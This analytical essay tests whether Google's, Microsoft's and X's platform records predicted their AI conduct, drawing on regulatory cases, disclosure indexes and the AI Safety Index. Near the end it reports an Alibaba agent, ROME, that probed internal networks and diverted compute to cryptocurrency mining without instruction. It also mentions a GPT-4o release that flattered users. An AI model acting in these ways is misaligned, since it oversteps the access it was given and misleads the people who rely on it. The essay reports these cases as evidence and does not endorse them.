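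The index also gives a base rate for late safety information. Only four of the 13 developers had tested their model's risks before release and published the results at the same time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. None of the four runs a social platform. Google, Meta and xAI, which do or have a sister company that does, all failed. This looks like support for the critics, but nine of the 13 failed, and if the failures had fallen at random, the chance that all three would be among them is

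$$\frac{9}{13}\times\frac{8}{12}\times\frac{7}{11} \approx 0.29.$$

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 Google, Microsoft and five other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect their secrets and report their models' limitations. Nine more companies signed later, but xAI, which Musk had just announced when the first group signed, never did.

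Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024. Google scored 23 out of 30 (76.7%) and Microsoft 22 (73.3%), against an average of 53%. Two scorers working independently at first disagreed on about a quarter of all the judgements, so a one-indicator gap is weak evidence that Google did better than Microsoft.

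The scores measure what companies say they do. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that contradicted it. Only Google and one other company got the point for giving trust and safety staff real authority, which Google earned by documenting how its staff review products before launch. The scoring used no press reports or leaks, so it didn't count Bloomberg's account of Bard, in which a manager overruled her reviewers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no platforms, scored highest, at 83.3% and 80%.

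Google and Microsoft also tied on documentation in *MÖVE* (2026), a later German benchmark for models that public authorities might use. Google's best-scoring Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-4 each got 31 of 42 points on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act.

### What X's risk reports left out

The annual risk reports that the DSA requires fall between a transparency report and a safety framework. X has produced three, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. The first was due in August 2023, before Grok existed, so this criticism is fair only for the later two.

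X's assessment of child sexual abuse material is at least as troubling. In one report X called it a "highly adversarial area", meaning that offenders try to evade detection, but classed its spread as a "low risk item" on the grounds that its controls were working. Vergnolle also found that the reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and keeping children off the service. Children without accounts can still be harmed when someone else uploads photographs of them.

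X could answer that it was describing the risk that remained after its controls, which is a normal way to fill in a risk register. But its fingerprint matching could not recognise Grok's new pictures, and X would have had to address its own safety staff's warnings in any report that included Grok, where auditors would have read them.

### Laws that require the reports

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. The gaps for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 could violate this law, depending on whether a beta counts as a release and whether xAI had published the required information somewhere other than the model card. New York has passed a similar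 law, the RAISE Act, which applies from 2027.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI, a company without a platform, had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, which other safety researchers disputed, according to Fortune (2026). The law covers catastrophic risks such as mass casualties, so even full compliance would not have produced a report on Grok's pictures.

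Legal requirements seem to have made xAI more open. The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarise their training data, the subject on which xAI had scored zero. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* discloses that the company used more than a million hours of video, including videos from X.

### Scrutiny and the order of the firms

The prediction that X would restrict scrutiny of Grok is about half right. xAI published little, was late to publish on its biggest models, and left Grok out of the reports where regulators would look for it. But most developers were also late or vague, so this is weak evidence that Twitter's record mattered. Twitter's record was distinctive for stopping outsiders from investigating for themselves, and xAI has done less of this with Grok. It publishes system prompts, and in 2024 and 2025 it released the weights, the numbers that make up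 a trained model, of two older versions of Grok, so anyone could run and examine them. Outsiders could also count Grok's sexualised images because it replies in public on X.

Whether the firms kept their order on disclosure depends on whether X's record includes Twitter before Musk took over in October 2022. If it does, the prediction fails badly, because Twitter led on openness and Grok, the chatbot later launched on its network, came last. If the record starts with Musk, X was last in 2023 and xAI was last in 2025, as predicted. Google and Microsoft are too close to rank on AI disclosure, so only the bottom place can be tested, and a random guess would get that right one time in three.

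## Compliance with regulators

The eleventh prediction was that the three firms would rank in the same order on willingness to obey regulators over AI as they had over their platforms. Written promises are the best place to start, because a regulator can compare them with what the firm did next without first arguing about what the law requires.

### Three consent orders

American regulators often put such promises in a consent order, a binding settlement in which a firm agrees to change its practices. At the FTC, staff investigate and draft a complaint, and the firm signs an agreement without admitting anything. The commissioners then vote, and the public has 30 days to comment before the commissioners make the order final, which gives it the force of law. The FTC generally can't fine a firm the first time it deceives customers, but it can fine a firm for breaking an order. The maximum fine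 was $11,000 per violation in 2002 and $16,000 by 2011.

Microsoft accepted an order in 2002 over Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one account. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated how well it protected the accounts, kept a history of sign-ins that its privacy policy did not mention, and misled parents about how much control a children's version gave them over what websites collected. The FTC did not cite any break-in. Microsoft agreed to run a security programme and have an independent professional certify it every two years. The twenty-year order expired in December 2022, five months before hackers used a key from Passport's successor to steal American officials' email.

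Google's FTC order came from the launch of its social network, Buzz. According to the FTC, Google enrolled some Gmail users in parts of Buzz even after they clicked "Nah, go to my inbox". The agency also said Google did too little to warn those who joined that it would publish the names of the people they emailed most, who in some cases were patients or former spouses. In 2011 Google agreed to run a privacy programme, the first that the agency had required of any company, and to undergo outside audits for 20 years. The order runs until 2031, so Google built and launched Gemini under it.

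Twitter's order became final the same year. It followed break-ins in which hackers took administrative control of the service. The FTC alleged that the hackers could read tweets that users had marked private and post from any account. SC Media reported in *FTC finalizes settlement with Twitter over privacy* that the order barred Twitter from misleading people about security or privacy for 20 years and required an outside audit every two years for ten years.

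### Three broken promises

Google breached its FTC order within months. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its advertising cookies, small files that track people from site to site. For several months in 2011 and 2012 it placed the cookies anyway, often by using an exception in Safari's blocking. Google paid $22.5 million, at the time the FTC's largest penalty for violating an order. One commissioner voted against the settlement because it let Google deny liability.

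Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. The practice lasted from 2013 to 2019 and affected more than 140 million users, according to the US Department of Justice. In May 2022, five months before Musk bought the company, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million.

Microsoft never paid a penalty over the Passport order, but it broke a similar promise to the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2009 Microsoft had settled an antitrust case by agreeing to show European Windows users a screen offering rival browsers. A Windows update omitted the screen for 14 months, and about 15 million people never saw it.

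| Firm | Promise | Breach | Penalty | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Buzz order, 2011 | Safari cookies, 2011–12 | $22.5 million, 2012 | 4 hours of revenue |
| Microsoft | Browser choice, 2009 | Missing screen, 2011–12 | €561 million, 2013 | 3½ days |
| Twitter | Security order, 2011 | Security details used for ads, 2013–19 | $150 million, 2022 | 11 days |

All three broke a binding commitment. Facebook did too, paying $5 billion in 2019 for violating a privacy order it had accepted in 2012. Knowing only that a firm had once broken its word to a regulator would therefore barely have helped a forecaster predict which of the three would behave worst with AI. Comparing the penalties wouldn't have helped either, since they depend on how much each authority's law allows. The breaches differ more in character. Microsoft had little to gain from the missing screen and was bound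 to be caught, while Google's and Twitter's breaches both served their advertising businesses, and Twitter's lasted six years.

### Complying, appealing and attacking

Microsoft cooperated with regulators on privacy, where little money was at stake, but on competition only after losing. Microsoft (2002) described a year spent answering the FTC's questions about Passport and promised to exceed the standard in the order. On competition, the company spent the 2000s fighting the European Commission over a 2004 antitrust decision. In 2008 the Commission fined it €899 million for not obeying that decision, a sum that a court reduced. Microsoft later apologised for failing to show some Windows users the browser choice screen it had promised the Commission.

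Google has tended to settle cases in the United States and appeal them in Europe. It challenged all three antitrust fines that the European Commission imposed on it between 2017 and 2019, which totalled more than €8 billion. A court annulled the smallest in 2024, so at least one appeal had merit.

Twitter's previous management settled with the FTC and paid. After Musk bought the company, its heads of privacy, security and compliance resigned within two weeks, and the FTC began demanding information. In July 2023 X asked a federal court to end the FTC's order and stop the agency from questioning Musk under oath, arguing that bias had tainted the investigation. A judge refused that November. The FTC later reported that Musk had told staff to give the Twitter Files journalists full access to the company's systems, and that employees had prevented a likely breach of the order by disregarding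 his instruction.

X then became the first company fined under the DSA. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). It objected that the blue checkmark suggested X had verified people who had only paid for it, that X's public archive of advertisements was poor, and that X obstructed researchers. Musk responded by calling for the abolition of the EU. He also shut down the Commission's advertising account, although the Commission had stopped buying ads on X two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

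X, Musk and xAI's holding company appealed in February 2026. ADF International, an advocacy group that backs the appeal, reproduced a statement in which X complained of a superficial investigation and procedural failings "suggesting prosecutorial bias". In September the US government asked to join the case on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission based the fine on everything Musk controls, including unrelated companies. The dispute is partly about whom to regulate, because the Commission treated Musk as the regulated party and the US government wants it to be the company.

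X has complied more than its public stance suggests. In July 2026 the European Commission approved X's plan to improve its ad archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and drop the contract terms that forbid them to collect it, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission thought the arrangements for auditing the plan were too weak. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, which would concede much of what it is contesting in court.

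### Rules written for AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, lets developers show voluntarily that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. Microsoft and Google signed all three, though Google warned that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta signed none of the chapters. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models in August 2026, and procedures adopted in July let it evaluate models directly, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Critics mostly accuse xAI of neglecting safety,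 so its decision to sign the safety chapter counts slightly in its favour.

The firms' positions on American state AI laws don't neatly match their reputations. Musk supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers responsible for testing their largest models for catastrophic risks. Google opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and others were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Meanwhile, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the proposal. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

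X and xAI tend to challenge regulation in court. In September 2023, before Grok existed, X sued California over a law requiring platforms to report how they moderate several kinds of content. It later sued over state laws on political deepfakes. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026 a judge declined to suspend the law. The next month xAI sued Colorado over its law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side.

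A company that sues over a law has not necessarily broken it. X got much of what it wanted in its first California case, filed in 2023, when an appeals court found that parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment. Google has also sued California, over limits on personalised feeds for minors, though it more often leaves such lawsuits to trade associations. But X's case and xAI's first suit over AI both concerned compulsory disclosure, so the earlier case made the later one predictable.

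Google, Microsoft and X all gave way to European privacy regulators over AI, but only X's case went to court. In June 2023 Google delayed Bard's EU launch by about a month after Ireland's data protection commission objected that Google had told it too little about the chatbot. Microsoft's LinkedIn had started training models on British users' data without asking them, and stopped in September 2024 after the British regulator raised concerns. X had used Europeans' posts to train Grok, and agreed to stop only after the Irish regulator took it to the High Court in August 2024.

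Google also broke a regulatory commitment with its chatbot, Bard. In 2022 it had promised the French competition authority to negotiate openly with news publishers over its use of their work. In March 2024 the authority fined it €250 million for breaking several of its promises, partly because it had used publishers' content for Bard without telling them. Google did not contest the facts. The case resembles the Safari episode, since both times Google was already bound by a settlement and used other people's data without disclosing it to them. It is probably the best evidence that Google's older habits carried over into AI, though critics of YouTube hardly ever mention it.

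Microsoft's nearest equivalent is a smaller case from October 2025. The Australian consumer regulator sued it for raising the price of its office software when it added Copilot, without making clear that customers could keep a cheaper version that didn't include Copilot. Microsoft apologised within about ten days and offered refunds.

### The cases over Grok

Most of the open cases against xAI and X concern Grok's sexualised images of real people.

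| Authority | Opened | Question | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | Did X protect British users from illegal content? | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Did X assess and limit the risks of Grok on X? | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February 2026 | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully? | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
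| Paris prosecutors | July 2025, widened to the images in January 2026 | Did X or its managers commit crimes? | Criminal penalties |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November 2026 | Did the companies mislead consumers about safety? | In Virginia, $2,500 per wilful violation |

The Commission's inquiry covers Grok on X but not the separate app or website, because the DSA applies only to the largest platforms (Chan 2026, *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*). On the same day, the Commission widened its older inquiry into X's recommendations because X had said that Grok's AI would start choosing which posts people see. The Commission has no deadline, and Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, still described the inquiry as open and under heavy pressure from Washington.

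Ofcom has gone further, but it has found less than its critics hoped. Its researchers tested X and Grok in February and March using their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. They found that some unverified accounts could see pornography that should have been behind an age check, though only in particular conditions and not through the widely reported uses of Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X fixed this at once. On 14 October Ofcom set aside its questions about children's access to harmful material, without making a finding either way, and concentrated on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material. X had also promised Ofcom in May to review reported hate and terrorist posts, so here too it has made concessions when a regulator pressed it on something specific.

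*X marks the spot*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, argues that the British privacy case is legally simpler because its questions are not new. The Information Commissioner's Office must decide whether either firm had a lawful basis for turning someone's photograph into a sexual picture, and whether they built in safeguards. The Irish regulator opened a similar case about two weeks later.

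The French case is the only criminal one. Paris prosecutors were already investigating whether X had manipulated its recommendations when they extended the inquiry to Grok's denials of the Holocaust, and then to the sexual images. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February. Musk did not attend a voluntary interview in April. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. X has called the investigation politically motivated, and in 2025 it refused to hand over data on its recommendation software.

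The American suits rest on consumer protection law, so the states have to prove deception, not just harm. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop the images. Virginia argues that X's January statements about new limits were misleading because the app and website still made such images. It wants a court order, the profits from the alleged violations and a penalty for each one, so the total would depend on how the court counts them. Ten thousand violations would cost $25 million, and a million would cost $2.5 billion. Both complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026), so they add little independent confirmation of what the reporters found.

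Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster than any of these authorities, blocking Grok in January. Malaysia lifted its block on the 23rd after X added protections. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools, which make it look as though a real person is undressed. The ban, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, is part of the AI Act. That law regulates AI systems wherever people use them, so the ban can cover the Grok app, which the DSA inquiry leaves out. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the ones it had.

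### Politics and priorities

Defenders of X reply that this list reflects who dislikes Musk. Both attorneys general who sued are Democrats. House Republicans published a report in March 2023 accusing the FTC of harassing Twitter, and the Trump administration regards the DSA as censorship. But politics can also help a firm. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the Justice Department's support for the appeal was its second intervention for a Musk company in three months.

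The reply is partly right about the number of cases. One episode, the January images, produced nearly everything in the table, so a tally of investigations would count the same conduct several times. The DSA also covers X as a platform. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to xAI facing more inquiries than Microsoft.

Politics is less convincing as an explanation of what the regulators found. The DSA fine did not depend on the opinions that X allowed, and the Commission has pursued firms with quite different politics. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, ordered the shopping site AliExpress in July to produce a compliance plan, and issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on 3 December (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia have no obvious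 stake in American party politics. X is not the only accused firm to use strong language, since TikTok called the findings against it "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026), but closing a regulator's advertising account, as X did, is unusual.

Politics may affect how the firms behave more than which firms regulators target. X can risk attacking the Commission partly because it has Washington's support. Microsoft and Google sell software and cloud services to the governments that regulate them, which gives them a commercial reason to be polite.

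### The order of the firms

If X's record starts with Musk's takeover, the platform histories correctly predict how the three companies rank on AI compliance. By October 2023 Microsoft was the most cooperative, Google settled some cases and fought others, and X was trying to escape its order. On AI, Microsoft signed the code and refunded customers, Google signed it but paid the French fine, and xAI signed a third of it and sued two states. The gap between Microsoft and Google is small, though, and anyone who gave full weight to Microsoft's long fight with the Commission would rank them equally.

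The prediction is much weaker if the record includes the earlier Twitter. That company had settled twice with the FTC and paid its penalty, which put it roughly level with Google, so its history gave no reason to expect that it would rank last by a wide margin. A random ordering of the three firms would also be right one time in six. Two specific repeated behaviors are better evidence than the ranking, because fewer firms would show either by chance: Google's undisclosed use of other people's data while under a settlement, and X's lawsuits against disclosure laws.

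## Scoring the predictions and testing other explanations

Each of the twelve predictions gets two marks. The first is for whether it came true. This is yes if the prediction fits most of the cases it covers, partly if it fits about half of them or only some of its wording holds, and no otherwise. The second is for whether the conduct was diagnostic, meaning rarer among firms without such a record. X's record starts with Musk's purchase of Twitter, because most critics of Grok have his habits in mind.

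| Prediction | Did it come true? | Was it diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Google rushes out AI products, then narrows them | Yes. Google paused Gemini's images of people and cut back AI Overviews, though it expanded Bard. | No. OpenAI and Apple also withdrew faulty AI features. |
| 2. Google relaxes its content rules under political pressure | No. Gemini stayed stricter on elections than YouTube. | No. Google's clearest change, on weapons, came a year after OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use. |
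| 3. Microsoft releases another poorly tested chatbot | Partly. Microsoft tested Sydney in India but failed to act on at least one complaint. | No. Scatter Lab had to withdraw Lee Luda after three weeks. |
| 4. Microsoft has learned from Tay | Partly. Microsoft limited Bing Chat within ten days, but its testing had fallen short. | No. Together with the third prediction, this covers nearly every possible outcome. |
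| 5. Microsoft fixes AI security faults only after outsiders expose them | Partly. Recall and the missing Copilot logs fit, but faults that Microsoft finds itself seldom become public. | No. Outsiders find faults at most software firms. |
| 6. Grok has few safety staff and safeguards | Yes. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. | Partly. OpenAI had dozens, but other young developers also have weak safeguards. |
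| 7. X and xAI blame users and critics | Partly. xAI blamed staff and code in 2025, then users in 2026. | Partly. Many firms deny fault, but few sue their users. |
| 8. xAI restricts scrutiny of Grok | Partly. xAI documented its biggest models late but published system prompts. | No. Nine of 13 developers failed to publish risk tests on time. |
| 9. Protections for children follow launch | Partly. Grok's came late, but Google had filters ready when it admitted teenagers. | No. OpenAI and Character.AI were late too. |
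| 10. The firms keep their order on disclosure | Partly. X stayed last, but Google and Microsoft are too close to rank. | No. A random guess gets last place right one time in three. |
| 11. The firms keep their order on compliance | Yes. Microsoft was the most cooperative and X the least, as in 2023. | Partly. Chance alone gives this order one time in six. |
| 12. Political rules follow the owner at X and the government elsewhere | Partly. xAI changed Grok after Musk complained, but Gemini and Copilot did not clearly follow the White House. | Yes, for X. Few companies adjust a product so openly to one person's opinions. |

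The predictions score 7 out of 12 if a yes counts as one point and a partly as half a point. Four of those points come from predictions that were not diagnostic, meaning they would have done about as well for a firm with no such history. The other three come from predictions about Grok's safeguards, blame, compliance and politics, which are mostly useful as evidence about X. No prediction about Google or Microsoft alone was diagnostic.

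The prediction about Microsoft's security deserves little credit because its wording fits almost any software firm, even though Recall had the clearest link to an older record. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that never ran a social platform, left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. The security firm Wiz found it, and DeepSeek closed it within about half an hour, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of report cards on AI developers. A narrower forecast, that Microsoft would build an AI feature into Windows that stored private data carelessly and was on by default, would have been much harder to get right by luck.

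### Putting OpenAI's name into the predictions

Six of the predictions could describe any AI company: a rollback after an outcry, poor testing, few safety staff, blaming others, restricting scrutiny and late protections for children. OpenAI had no platform record, so applying these predictions to it gives a rough placebo test.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, although some testers had said it felt slightly off, and withdrew it within days. It did not ask ChatGPT users their ages until five months after launch. When Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's advice to a gunman at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that the chatbot was not responsible. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that reviewers had already urged the company to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims".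 However, OpenAI had far more safety staff than xAI and published its risk results on time.

Scored the same way, OpenAI gets 3.5 points out of 6 and the three platform firms get 4. Reasonable scorers could easily differ by half a point. But OpenAI is the control firm with the most public trouble. Anthropic, which admits only adults, would score close to zero. The two firms without a platform therefore differ from each other much more than OpenAI differs from the three platform firms.

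### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index, published since 2024, provides a second assessment of the firms' AI conduct. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems more capable than people), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

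The winter scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

| Developer | Consumer platform before its chatbot | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Current Harms, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
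| Anthropic | None | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | None | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | YouTube, through its parent | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | 1.10 | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | None | 1.12 | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Shopping sites, through its parent | 0.98 | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | X, through its sister company | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | None | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- |
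| Mistral | None | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The four developers with a consumer platform behind them average 1.21, and the five without one average 1.32. That difference is tiny compared with the range among the firms without a platform, from Anthropic at the top to the French company Mistral at the bottom. Knowing only whether a developer had a platform therefore barely helps predict its grade. Whether the platform's record was good or bad could still matter, since this comparison treats YouTube and X alike.

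The institute chose developers mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard, and Microsoft is not among them. The nearest substitute is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve companies' written safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%, so the three firms compared here are nearly level on paper. xAI published the most detailed account of how somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon, but it scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve, on what it would do to reduce such risks. The study judges only what companies have written, not whether they follow it.

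### How far to trust the grades

The institute relies mostly on what companies disclose, and it admits that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor transparency. It also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are also advocates. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards. The grades also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta released new models in July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*), so the panel had judged earlier models.

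A more serious problem for testing the critics' claim is that the grades depend partly on platform history. One reviewer marked Meta down as "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million verdict in New Mexico. That verdict concerned the safety of Meta's platforms, and Meta had tried to keep any mention of its chatbots out of the trial. If reviewers lower an AI grade because of a platform's record, the grade will match the record whether or not the record foreshadowed the company's AI conduct. The index also relies on much of the same evidence as the other marks, since xAI's F in Current Harms rests partly on January's sexualised images, which also feature in the marks for Grok's safeguards and xAI's blaming of users.

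The model tests in the index are more independent, and they show little difference between Google and xAI. On HELM Safety, a set of five Stanford tests covering areas such as social bias and resistance to harmful requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 both averaged 0.87 out of 1. They also tied at 0.77 on AIR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, and at 0.57 on TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness. On a fourth set, from the Center for AI Safety, Grok did better overall but was easier to manipulate when acting as an agent.

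These ties are less exact than they look. Google scored 0.00 on one of the five HELM tests, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. A model that guessed at random would do better, so the zero probably reflects answers in the wrong format. The published average leaves out the zero, and including it would lower Google's average to 0.70, well below xAI's. Google's AIR-Bench average is also lower than all four category scores printed beneath it, so it can't be an average of those scores.

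Even so, these test results would not lead anyone to expect a C for Google and an F for xAI in Current Harms. The difference in grades comes mainly from conduct, such as how quickly each company dealt with a faulty image tool. But the four test sets are mostly about text, so they provide little evidence of how easily either company's image tool would have undressed a stranger in a photograph.

### How easily an order matches by chance

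Both the compliance prediction and the index invite a comparison of rankings. Suppose that platform history has no bearing on AI conduct, so that every order of the firms on AI is equally likely. With $n$ firms there are $n!$ possible orders, and the chance that the AI order matches the platform order exactly is

$$P(\text{perfect match}) = \frac{1}{n!}, \qquad \frac{1}{3!} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%, \qquad \frac{1}{4!} = \frac{1}{24} \approx 4\%.$$

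With three firms, even a perfect match between the platform and AI rankings is weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio against chance is at most 6, and it would reach 6 only if platform records determined the AI ranking with certainty, which is implausible. A fourth firm would strengthen the test considerably by raising the maximum to 24.

Ranking Digital Rights scores companies' published policies on privacy, free expression and governance, and did not design its ranking with chatbots in mind. *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) puts Microsoft first with 50%. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* gives Alphabet, Google's parent, 49% and Meta 47%. X came seventh. Google, Meta and X are therefore in the same order as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the AI Safety Index, which would happen by chance one time in six.

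The match depends on the year, though. Twitter had long ranked first in the same ranking, including in 2022, the last edition before Musk's purchase. Its fall was the largest for any company in the ranking's history. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) notes that X had removed many of the transparency reports published by the earlier management. A critic who used the 2022 edition would have put Twitter at the top, but then found xAI at the bottom. The 2025 edition also covers a period after Grok's launch, so it is not purely a platform record. If a critic could pick between two unrelated platform rankings, the chance of at least one match rises to $1 - (5/6)^2 \approx 31\%$.

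Adding Microsoft requires Stelling and colleagues' scores, which put Meta first, then Google, Microsoft and xAI. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. It uses $d_i$, the number of places by which firm $i$ differs between them. Microsoft and Meta each move two places, and Google and X stay put:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{4 \times 15} = 0.2.$$

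Of the 24 possible orders, 11 agree with the platform ranking at least this well, so a random order would match it as closely almost half the time. The disagreement between the two rankings is also weak evidence, because only five percentage points separate the best of the four firms from the worst.

### Competition, age and size

Every developer in the index faced the same race, which explains much of what the firms did in common, such as Google's hurry to announce Bard after ChatGPT succeeded. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, which never ran platforms, have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

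Competition is a worse explanation of the differences. Equal competitive pressure would not explain why Anthropic is at 2.66 and Mistral at 0.33. Unequal pressure could, if firms trying to catch up cut more corners. xAI fits that pattern because Grok trailed far behind ChatGPT, but Microsoft fits less well because it rushed out Bing Chat when it was ahead of Google.

Company age predicts the grades surprisingly well. The three developers with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. There are 84 ways to choose three developers out of nine, so the three youngest would take the bottom three places by chance only about 1% of the time. A young company has had less time to hire safety staff, write procedures and learn from its own scandals.

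This calculation has the same weakness as the critics' precedents, because nobody proposed age as an explanation before seeing the grades. It also fits one edition much better than another. In winter 2025 xAI came fourth, ahead of Meta, which was nineteen years older. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had the best grade in the 2024 edition, a C, according to the United Nations University. Young companies may be more likely to do poor safety work, but evidently not all of them do.

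Company size explains little. Alibaba is enormous and scored 0.87, while Anthropic was far smaller when it first came top. Customer type may matter more. In the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, the three most open developers all sold mainly to businesses, which presumably ask for documentation before they buy. But customer type can't explain why Google scored much higher than xAI, since both target the general public.

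### The owner's aims

The companies that came first and last in the index had leaders with very different views of AI. Anthropic, which came first, was founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety. Reviewers called Mistral, which came last, the most dismissive of the companies about the risks of advanced AI. Neither company had a history of running platforms, so their leaders' aims seem a better guide to the grades than platform history.

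However, the comparison is partly circular, because reviewers grade companies on whether their leaders acknowledge catastrophic risk and whether the company has a strategy for it. A leader who thinks such fears are exaggerated will lose marks even if the company's chatbot never harms anyone. The prediction also depends on which of a leader's aims are considered. Musk's views on free speech were much more informative about Grok than his views on safety. He has warned about AI for years and supported California's SB 1047, but reviewers found a gap between his statements and xAI's conduct.

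We cannot separate Musk's aims from X's record with the available evidence, because he determined both. A useful test would need either another chatbot owner with similar opinions who ran no platform, or a platform run by Musk with a chatbot that someone else controlled, and neither exists.

### Technology that nobody controlled well

All the developers built products that surprised them. During a routine training run, an Alibaba agent called ROME began probing internal networks and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's firewall caught it, not the research team. OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits from families who say a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, which has no platform history, over harm to minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and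 Irwin, 2026) reported that the attorneys general borrowed the legal approach from New Mexico's case against Meta, a platform company.

Immature technology probably best explains Bing Chat's odd behaviour in long conversations, which came from the way language models continue a text. It also explains why no developer in the index scored better than a C+. It can't explain how a company reacts once it knows about a fault. Reviewers credited Alibaba with dealing properly with ROME. X already knew about the fault in Grok's image tool by January 2026, because the tool had been doing what users asked for months and X's own safety staff had warned about it.

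### Grades that moved while the histories stood still

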